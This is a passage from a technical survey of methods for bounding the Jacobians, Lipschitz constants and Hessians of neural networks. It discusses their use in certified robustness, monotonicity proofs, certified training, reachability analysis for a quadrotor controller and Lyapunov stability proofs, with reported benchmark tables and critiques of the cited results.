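where Δh is now the column of output changes for a whole layer. Geometrically, M describes an ellipsoid that contains every change the layer can undergo when the input changes by one unit. It starts as the identity matrix. At each layer, the method:

1. bounds how fast each pre-activation can change, which for a neuron with weight row w is √(wM⁻¹wᵀ);
2. multiplies this rate by the radius of the region and adds and subtracts the result from the pre-activation at the centre, which gives the neuron's range;
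3. converts the ranges to slope ranges;
4. solves a small semidefinite program for the weights, with the aim of reducing how far the next weight matrix can stretch the ellipsoid, and computes the new M.

Each program involves only neighbouring layers, so the total running time grows in proportion to depth. The drawback is that the method chooses each layer's weights by looking just one layer ahead and cannot revise them later.

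The most accurate variant has one weight per neuron. A faster one has a single weight per layer, and the fastest replaces the program with a formula. Xu and Sivaranjani tested all three on random networks with five inputs and ELU activations, over a ball of radius 1. The most accurate variant gave these bounds:

| Neurons per layer | 30 layers | 40 layers | 50 layers | 60 layers | 70 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
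| 60 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 55 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 80 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1,253 | 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 100 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,902 | 6,496 | 11,026 |
| 120 | 0.0063 | 8,307 | 37,259 | 9.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 4,764 |

Twelve bounds are below 0.01, eight are above 50, and none are in between. A feedback loop would produce this pattern. Narrow pre-activation ranges give narrow slope ranges, which keep the ellipsoid small, and a small ellipsoid gives narrow ranges in the next layer. If the ranges are too wide in early layers, the slope ranges and the ellipsoid grow too, which widens the ranges in later layers. The printed slope rule for ELU contains an error, so the values below 0.01 are worth checking against the code.

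When the loop fails, the local method can be worse than a global one. For these deep networks, Xu and Sivaranjani ran LipSDP on blocks of ten layers and multiplied the results. This gave a smaller bound than the local method on five of the eight networks with large bounds. For the network with 60 layers of 60 neurons, another global semidefinite method, GLipSDP, gave a bound of 3.4 instead of 55. LipSDP run on the whole network also gave a tighter bound on 11 of 20 smaller ReLU networks with 5 to 25 layers.

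On the largest network, with 70 layers of 120 neurons, the three variants gave bounds of 4,764 in 24 minutes, 52,767 in 6 minutes and 28 million in 3.4 seconds on a laptop. The norm product was 8 × 10¹⁴. LipSDP in blocks took 27 minutes with three parallel processes, and GLipSDP did not finish within an hour. In Xu and Sivaranjani's timings with 60 neurons per layer, LipSDP took 28 seconds for 10 layers and 417 seconds for 25. This looks closer to cubic growth in depth than to the exponential growth they describe.

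The paper compares its method only with other methods for the 2-norm, most of which give global bounds, so we don't know how it would compare with RecurJac or linear bounds on the same region.

### The largest networks so far

The six-layer CIFAR-10 network appears to be the largest for which anyone has published a sound local bound. By the layer sizes Shi and colleagues give, it has about 94,000 hidden neurons and 4.7 million weights. The 70-layer networks of Xu and Sivaranjani are much deeper but have at most 8,280 hidden neurons. Shi and colleagues say their method still has difficulty with networks such as ResNet, which has tens of convolutional layers, on full-size ImageNet photographs.

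The bounds available for larger networks seem to be global. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) reports a bound of 65,464 for an 18-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet. One competing semidefinite method failed on this network because its matrices were too large.

In transformers, the networks behind language models, self-attention layers replace each token (a piece of the input) with a weighted average over all the tokens, and the weights also depend on the tokens. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out that self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant unless the inputs are bounded. For example, let two tokens be the numbers x1 and x2, and let the first output be their average with weights proportional to exp(x1²) and exp(x1x2). At x1 = 0 and x2 = R, the derivative of this output with respect to x1 is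 R²/4 + 1/2, which grows without limit as R does.

The R²/4 term comes from the attention weights shifting between tokens, which happens fastest when the weights are equal. The term almost vanishes when nearly all the weight is on one token. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, use the distribution of the weights to derive a local bound for a self-attention block. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (2026) bounds the Jacobian of a multi-head attention layer by treating changes in the weights separately from changes in the averaged values.

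These bounds cover single blocks or layers. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) bounds a whole transformer by multiplying the constants of successive operations and adding those of parallel ones. Like the norm product, this bound ignores whether the layers' worst directions align, and it is not restricted to a region around a particular input. Luo and colleagues list constraining the Lipschitz constants of transformers as an open problem. No one seems to have published a sound local bound for a whole transformer yet, like those for the image classifiers above.

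### Rounding errors

A proof that a bound is sound assumes exact arithmetic, but the program that computes the bound rounds its results. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) reports that earlier researchers showed this rounding can make a certified radius too large, and found inputs within that radius that change the network's decision. A program can prevent this by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up, which makes the intervals slightly wider. It could also use exact fractions, but they take far too long for the matrix 2-norms of large networks.

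A tiny numerical error can make the program treat a neuron's slope as fixed when it should be undecided. If the lower end of a pre-activation range is −10⁻⁹ but the program computes +10⁻⁹, it sets the slope to 1 and misses the inputs where the slope is 0. The computed Lipschitz constant may then be wrong by much more than 10⁻⁹, even though outputs change very little across the thin slice of the region containing those inputs.

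Semidefinite solvers also return approximate solutions, which may slightly violate the required inequalities. Xu and Sivaranjani check the relevant matrix after solving each program and switch to a simpler variant if the check fails. They also cap the weights, because the weights for fixed neurons can otherwise grow without limit and destabilize the calculation. These safeguards reduce the risk but don't eliminate it, because the check uses rounded arithmetic.

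Computing the network's output also introduces rounding errors, which even a correct proof about the exact function does not cover. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, which equals 0 in double precision if the computer works from left to right and rounds down. If we replace the 1 with an input x, the exact function is x, with Lipschitz constant 1. The rounded function is 0 for 0 ≤ x < 2 and jumps to 2 at x = 2. Between the largest double-precision number below 2 and 2 itself, the output changes by about 9 × 10¹⁵ times as much as the input.

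The constant is still useful if we also have a limit E on the rounding error of the network's output anywhere in the region. The outputs that the computer produces for x and y then differ by at most

L‖x − y‖ + 2E.

E has to allow for different orders of addition, since *TAO* (2025) notes that the order can vary with the hardware, the software and even the scheduling of a single run. The extra term would be negligible for most of the bounds above, but not for the network with a constant of 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. That network's exact outputs differ by at most 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ across the ball, while rounding in single precision can change a number near 1 by about 6 × 10⁻⁸.

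## What Jacobian bounds are used for

### Certified radii

Suppose a classifier assigns an input x0 to class c. For any other class j, the margin g_j(x0) = f_c(x0) − f_j(x0) is the winning score's lead over that class. If L_j bounds the local Lipschitz constant of g_j on the ball of radius R around x0, a change of size r ≤ R lowers the margin by at most L_j r. The decision therefore stays the same for every change smaller than

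min(R, g_j(x0)/L_j over all j ≠ c).

The cap at R is needed because L_j is valid only inside the ball. Choosing R is a compromise because a small ball gives a small L_j but also a low cap.

In the running example, suppose a classifier outputs "yes" whenever f exceeds 0.2. At x = 0.5, f is 0.5, so the margin is 0.3. The function is flat from 0 to 2, so the local constant around x is 0 up to radius 0.5 and jumps to 1 just beyond that. The formula certifies a radius of 0.5 with R = 0.5, but at most 0.3 with any larger R. The classification first changes at x = −0.3, which is 0.8 away from the input.

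Zhang and colleagues recover the difference by using many balls at once. On the straight line from x0 to x, a point at distance t from x0 lies in the ball of radius t, so the output changes there at a rate of at most L(t), the constant for that smaller ball. Hence

|g(x) − g(x0)| ≤ ∫ L(t) dt, for t from 0 to R,

and the integral is never more than L(R) · R. In the example, the integral stays at 0 until t = 0.5, then grows at rate 1 and reaches 0.3 at exactly 0.8.

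A program can replace the integral with a sum by dividing R into equal steps and using the constant at the outer end of each. Zhang and colleagues used 30 steps, so testing a single radius required computing 30 Lipschitz bounds.

They compared RecurJac with Fast-Lip on MNIST networks with 1,024 neurons per layer, with and without adversarial training against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. The average certified radii for 100 images, in the ∞-norm and against the class with the second-highest score, were:

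| Network | Training | Fast-Lip | RecurJac |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers | Normal | 0.01802 | 0.02256 |
| 3 layers | Adversarial | 0.09639 | 0.11573 |
| 4 layers | Normal | 0.01602 | 0.02104 |
| 4 layers | Adversarial | 0.04232 | 0.07350 |

RecurJac's radii are 20% to 74% larger. This gain is modest given that its Lipschitz bounds were sometimes smaller by orders of magnitude, but those large gaps occurred on deeper networks. The bounds also tend to rise steeply with the radius, so even a much smaller bound at one radius may only slightly increase the radius at which the guaranteed margin reaches zero.

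Adversarial training raised the radius that RecurJac certifies by a factor of 5.1 on the smaller network and 3.5 on the larger one. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the training works. Some of the increase may come from tighter bounds, since the certified radius depends on both the network and the method. The largest radius in the table is still well below the 0.3 used in training.

### Why not bound the output directly?

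To certify a decision, we only need to know that the margin stays positive, and a verifier can bound the margin directly. Using the Lipschitz constant instead can certify a much smaller radius than the true one, because the constant bounds increases in the margin as well as decreases. If the margin is g(x) = 1 + 10|x|, the constant is 10 and the certified radius at x = 0 is 0.1, although the margin never falls below 1.

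The published results mostly support this objection. In the 2018 tests by Weng and colleagues, bounding the output with Fast-Lin certified larger radii than Fast-Lip in the ∞-norm, although Fast-Lip did better on a shallow network in the 1-norm. Zhang and colleagues mention direct linear bounds as an alternative but don't compare RecurJac with them. A direct bound is probably the better choice for certifying one image in the ∞-norm.

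A Jacobian bound is more useful than a lower bound on the margin when more than one input matters. It limits how quickly the scores can change between any two points in the ball, so one calculation also covers other inputs there. For another input x1 in the ball, the decision stays the same up to a distance of g(x1)/L from x1, or up to the edge of the ball if that is closer. A lower bound on the margin shows only that the decision is the same throughout the ball.

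Entrywise bounds also keep the inputs apart. With M_ij as before,

|f_i(x) − f_i(y)| ≤ Σ_j M_ij |x_j − y_j|,

which covers changes of any shape within the region, such as a large change to one input and tiny changes to the rest. And the interval for an entry may reveal its sign, which the Lipschitz constant discards.

### Proving that an output rises with an input

If the lower bound on ∂f_i/∂x_j is positive throughout a convex region, then raising input j while holding the others fixed always raises output i. This follows from applying the argument in the first section to the line on which only x_j changes, and it holds even if the function has kinks along that line.

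A method can fail to show whether a function is increasing or decreasing even when its Lipschitz bound is exact. For the running example on [−0.4, −0.2], RecurJac with interval pre-activation bounds gave the correct Lipschitz constant, 1, but its interval for the derivative was [−1, 1], which allows either sign.

Shi and colleagues tested this use on the Adult dataset, which contains census records for predicting whether a person has a high income. They took 100 people and five numerical inputs. For each person and input, the region let that input vary over its full range in the data and fixed everything else. The methods proved that the score for high income rises with the input for these shares of the 100 people:

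| Input | RecurJac | Linear bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 32% | 40% |
| Education level | 55% | 58% |
| Capital gain | 0% | 5% |
| Capital loss | 4% | 7% |
| Hours worked per week | 95% | 98% |

Neither method proved a falling score for anyone.

The percentages are lower limits on the true shares. For the other 60 people, the score may fall at some age, or the bounds may be too loose to show that it doesn't. A negative derivative at a single sampled age would show that a person's score does fall, but Shi and colleagues don't report checking for one. They conclude that the network learned little monotonicity in capital gains and losses, but loose bounds could also explain the low percentages. Capital gains in this dataset run from 0 to $99,999, and so wide a range probably leaves many neurons undecided.

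Shi and colleagues also describe the results in terms of the network's confidence in a high income, although they bound the derivative of only that class's score. If the network has a separate score for low income, its confidence depends on the difference between the two scores and can fall while both rise. The same method could bound the derivative of the difference instead, which would fix the mismatch.

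### Ruling out stationary points

A stationary point is an input where the gradient is zero, such as a smooth local minimum or a saddle point. Gradient-based searches can get stuck there. If the bounds show that one entry of the gradient is always positive or always negative in a region, the region has no stationary points, however uncertain the other entries are.

Zhang and colleagues used Jacobian bounds to measure how far each image is from any possible stationary point. They trained networks with 2 to 10 layers on MNIST, with 20 leaky ReLU neurons per hidden layer and a slope of 0.3 for negative inputs. For each of 500 images of the digit 1, they looked for the largest ball around the image in which at least one entry of the gradient of the "1" score keeps its sign.

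For the two-layer network the radius was infinite, so the score has no stationary point. This can happen because every slope s_i in the formula for one hidden layer, Σ s_i p_i, lies between 0.3 and 1 here. If 0.3 times the sum of the positive weight products p_i exceeds the absolute sum of the negative ones, the Jacobian entry is positive for every input. With 784 pixels, at least one may well meet this condition. An ordinary ReLU network could not pass this test over all inputs, because its slopes can all be 0.

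The average radius shrank steadily as layers were added. Zhang and colleagues infer that finding the smallest change that fools the network becomes harder with depth. Bounds that loosen with depth would produce the same trend, though, since the method's radius is only a lower limit on the distance to the nearest stationary point. Distinguishing these explanations would require exact distances, at least for the small networks.

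### Training with a local bound

Certification succeeds only if the network's bound is small, so it makes sense to include the bound in training. This rules out slow methods, because training requires a new bound for every image at every step. *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds* uses the local norm product described earlier.

For each training image, the program does the following:

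1. It finds pre-activation ranges with interval arithmetic and deletes the rows and columns of the constant neurons.
2. It estimates the 2-norm of each reduced matrix and multiplies the estimates to get L.
3. It adds √2 εL to the score of every wrong class, where ε is the size of change to guard against. The factor √2 appears because a margin is the difference between two scores.
4. It computes the usual training loss from these worst-case scores and adjusts the weights.

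The ReLU with an upper limit, mentioned earlier, is min(relu(z), θ), and training adjusts θ separately for each neuron. An extra term in the loss,

max(0, u) + max(0, θ − l),

pushes each range [l, u] towards one of the two flat parts. After training, the program could delete more than 45% of the rows and columns.

The tests plugged the local bound into two existing methods that train with global Lipschitz bounds, BCP and GloRo. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the bound rules out a change of decision. For a network with six convolutional and two fully connected layers on CIFAR-10, and changes of up to 36/255 in the 2-norm, the results were:

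| Training method | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BCP | 65.7% | 51.3% |
| BCP with the local bound | 70.7% | 54.3% |
| GloRo | 70.7% | 49.3% |
| GloRo with the local bound | 76.4% | 51.3% |

Ordinary accuracy rose by more than certified accuracy. Training with a loose bound shrinks the weights more than robustness requires, so a tighter bound leaves the network freer to fit the data. With a capped version of MaxMin instead of ReLU, certified accuracy reached 60.7%, compared with 59.2% for the best earlier method. On TinyImageNet the gain over BCP was smaller, from 20.0% to 20.7%.

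Most of the improvement comes from training with the local bound. Applying it to a network already trained with BCP raised certified accuracy only from 51.3% to 51.8%. The BCP network had fewer varying neurons than the one trained with the local bound, yet its local bound was looser. Training with the local bound seems to remove the rows and columns that contribute most to the norms and leave the others free to vary.

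The norm estimates come from power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose until it settles on the direction the matrix stretches most. The estimate approaches the norm from below, so stopping early makes L too small. With two iterations from a random starting vector, ordinary accuracy was 76.7% but certified accuracy was only 0.5%, probably because training lowered the estimate without lowering the norm. Ten iterations raised certified accuracy to 51.6%. Two iterations gave 54.3% when they started from the vector saved for the same image and layer on the previous pass through the data.

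For the final evaluation, the iteration runs until the vector changes by less than 0.001, which took 137 iterations on average for one layer. Even then the estimate is slightly too low, so the certified accuracies are not strictly proven.

### Replacing neurons with linear functions

Capping a ReLU creates more inputs where its slope is 0. Han and Kim's grafting method instead replaces some undecided ReLUs with linear functions γz + ω, and sets the slope γ and offset ω by retraining on adversarially altered images.

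To pick the neurons, the method scores each one by multiplying the width of its pre-activation range by the largest weight that connects it to a selected neuron in the next layer. A neuron with a high score could add much uncertainty to that layer. The selection starts at the last layer, where it uses only how often each neuron is undecided, and works backwards. A further term in the loss pushes the slope u/(u − l) of each remaining upper line away from intermediate values.

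On a small convolutional CIFAR-10 network, for changes of up to 2/255 per pixel, Han and Kim report:

| Training | Lipschitz constant, ∞-norm | Accuracy on unaltered images | Verified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial only | 65.95 | 80.1% | 36.7% |
| Certified training with intervals | 20.82 | 61.5% | 49.5% |
| Grafting with the extra loss term | 16.63 | 71.1% | 52.0% |

The verified accuracies come from a separate program, α,β-CROWN, which proves them by bounding the output directly. The Lipschitz constant is used here to guide changes to the network.

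Which neurons are grafted hardly seems to matter. When Han and Kim grafted the neurons with the lowest scores, the constant was 17.49 and the verified accuracy was 51.7%. Nearly all the gain therefore comes from making some neurons linear and from the rest of the training procedure. Grafting without the extra loss term or weight pruning still gave a verified accuracy of 51.6%.

Two newer certified training methods did better than grafting on the same network, with verified accuracies of 57.0% and 58.3% and about the same ordinary accuracy. Training with them took around three hours, compared with 39 minutes for grafting without the extra loss term. On MNIST, an earlier grafting rule did better than the new one, with 95.3% compared with 81.8%.

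### From derivatives to approximation errors

In control, a neural network may steer a drone or model a robot's physics. Engineers then want to know every state the system can reach from a given set of starting states. This set usually can't be computed exactly, so programs replace the network with a simple function and bound the error.

Jacobian bounds limit the error of a linear approximation. Let w_ij be the furthest that J_ij can get from J_ij(x0) within the region. Integrating along the line from x0 to x, as in the first section, gives

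|f_i(x) − f_i(x0) − Σ_j J_ij(x0)(x_j − x0_j)| ≤ Σ_j w_ij |x_j − x0_j|.

This works for ReLU networks too, and if every neuron is fixed, the w_ij are 0 and the approximation is exact.

For smooth activation functions, we can also use the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of one output, which says how fast the gradient changes. On a 2-norm ball of radius r around x0, this gives a series of upper bounds on f:

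1. f(x0) + L r
2. f(x0) + ‖∇f(x0)‖ r + ½ K r²
3. f(x0) + ‖∇f(x0)‖ r + ½ max(λ, 0) r² + (1/6) Q r³

Here L bounds the norm of the gradient, K the norm of the Hessian and Q the Lipschitz constant of the Hessian, while λ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian at x0. For tanh on [0.5, 1.5], with constants for that interval, the three bounds are 1.15, 1.07 and 0.99, and the true maximum is 0.91. (For a single tanh we could read off the maximum directly, but not for a whole network.)

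A smaller ball favours the later formulas. Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks*, show that the second is at least as tight as the first exactly when

r ≤ 2(L − ‖∇f(x0)‖)/K.

The second formula thus helps most when the network's slope at x0 is much smaller than the Lipschitz constant and the slope changes slowly.

### Bounding the Hessian

With one hidden layer, the Hessian is a weighted sum of fixed matrices, one per neuron. Only the second derivatives of the activation function vary, and the pre-activation ranges limit them. For deeper networks, Sharifi and Fazlyab use

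‖∇²f‖₂ ≤ Σ_l A_l² B_l,

with one term per hidden layer. A_l bounds how fast the layer's pre-activations can change with the input. B_l bounds, over the neurons of the layer, the second derivative of the activation function times the derivative of f with respect to the neuron's output. So two bounds on first derivatives per layer, together with the curvature of the activation function, are enough to bound the second derivatives. The intervals that RecurJac and linear bounds compute on their way back from the output could supply the derivatives in B_l.

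For A_l, Sharifi and Fazlyab developed a local version of a method called LipLT. It splits each activation function into a linear part, whose slope is half the upper slope limit, and a remainder. The linear parts multiply out exactly, and only the remainders need a product of norms. For slopes between 0 and 1 and a single hidden layer, the Lipschitz bound is

½‖W_2 W_1‖ + ½‖W_2‖ ‖W_1‖.

For relu(y) + relu(−y), the product W_2 W_1 is 0 and the norm product is 2, so the bound is 1, the true constant.

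*Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) goes one derivative further and bounds Q, working through the network layer by layer. It computes L, K and Q once for all inputs, so only the output, gradient and Hessian at the centre of each region are local.

### The quadrotor test

Both papers tested their bounds on a simulated quadrotor with six state variables. Its controller is a tanh network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, trained to fly to a target while avoiding two spheres. The task is to enclose all reachable states over ten time steps. The program splits the input region until the upper and lower bounds are within a set tolerance:

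| Paper | Formula | Tolerance | Pieces | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharifi and Fazlyab | 1, constants from LipSDP | 0.01 | 4,890,000 | 679 |
| Sharifi and Fazlyab | 2, constants from local LipLT | 0.01 | 930,000 | 386 |
| Sharifi and Fazlyab | 2, constants from LipSDP | 0.01 | 460,000 | 181 |
| Entesari and Fazlyab | 2 | 0.01 | 908,000 | 320 |
| Entesari and Fazlyab | up to 3 | 0.01 | 120,000 | 109 |
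| Entesari and Fazlyab | 2 | 0.001 | 1,613,000 | 555 |
| Entesari and Fazlyab | up to 3 | 0.001 | 435,000 | 531 |

With the same source of constants, adding the gradient reduced the number of pieces by a factor of more than ten. It also made it possible to prove that the quadrotor avoids the spheres. The program that used only Lipschitz constants reached its memory limit before completing the proof.

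Adding the Hessian helped much less at the finer tolerance, where it reduced the number of pieces by 73% but the running time by only 4%. Each piece took about three and a half times as long because the program had to compute a Hessian and its largest eigenvalue. The formula also maximizes the linear and quadratic terms separately, although they may reach their maxima in different directions. This can leave an error proportional to r², even though the error of the quadratic approximation itself is of order r³.

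### Linearization errors in real time

A robot that plans its movements while operating has only milliseconds for its calculations. Planners often treat the system as linear near the planned path, and many ignore the error this causes. *GPU-Parallel Linearization Error Bounds for Real-Time Robust Optimal Control* (Fang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) bounds this error and feeds the bound back into the planner.

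For systems given by formulas, the bound on the linearization error starts from the exact expression ½ δᵀHδ, where δ is the deviation from the planned state in each variable and H is the Hessian at some point in the region. Plain interval arithmetic treats the two factors δ as independent. For the function x² around 0, with δ in [−r, r], it gives an error between −r² and r². Expanding the product first gives δ², which lies between 0 and r².

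A second improvement is to move from the planned state to the actual one by changing one variable at a time. While the first variable moves, the others are still at their planned values, so some entries of H need bounds only on a small part of the region. For x1²x2 around (0, 0), where the largest true error is r³, the expanded product bounds the error by 3r³, and changing one variable at a time reduces this bound to 2r³.

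For neural networks, Fang and colleagues take linear upper and lower bounds on the output from a verifier and subtract the linear approximation given by the Jacobian at the planned state. The difference is also linear, so its maximum over a box is easy to find. This requires no second derivatives, and is another case where direct output bounds can replace bounds on derivatives. The complete method handled systems with up to 168 state variables and updated its plans up to 67 times a second.

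### Proofs of stability

Some properties of controlled systems are themselves statements about derivatives. Suppose the state x moves at velocity F(x). To prove that it settles at a target, one can look for a Lyapunov function V, which is positive everywhere except at the target, where it is 0, and falls along every path. If V is a neural network, the second condition is

Σ_i (∂V/∂x_i) F_i(x) < 0,

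so a proof needs an upper bound on a sum of products of Jacobian entries and velocities. Li and colleagues (2025) and Vertovec and colleagues developed their linear bounds on derivatives, described earlier, for sums of this kind.

The signs of the derivatives decide whether V rises or falls, so a Lipschitz constant would not be enough here. At the target the velocity is 0, which makes the sum 0, so the strict inequality cannot hold on a region that contains the target. The proof has to leave out a small neighbourhood of the target and treat it separately.
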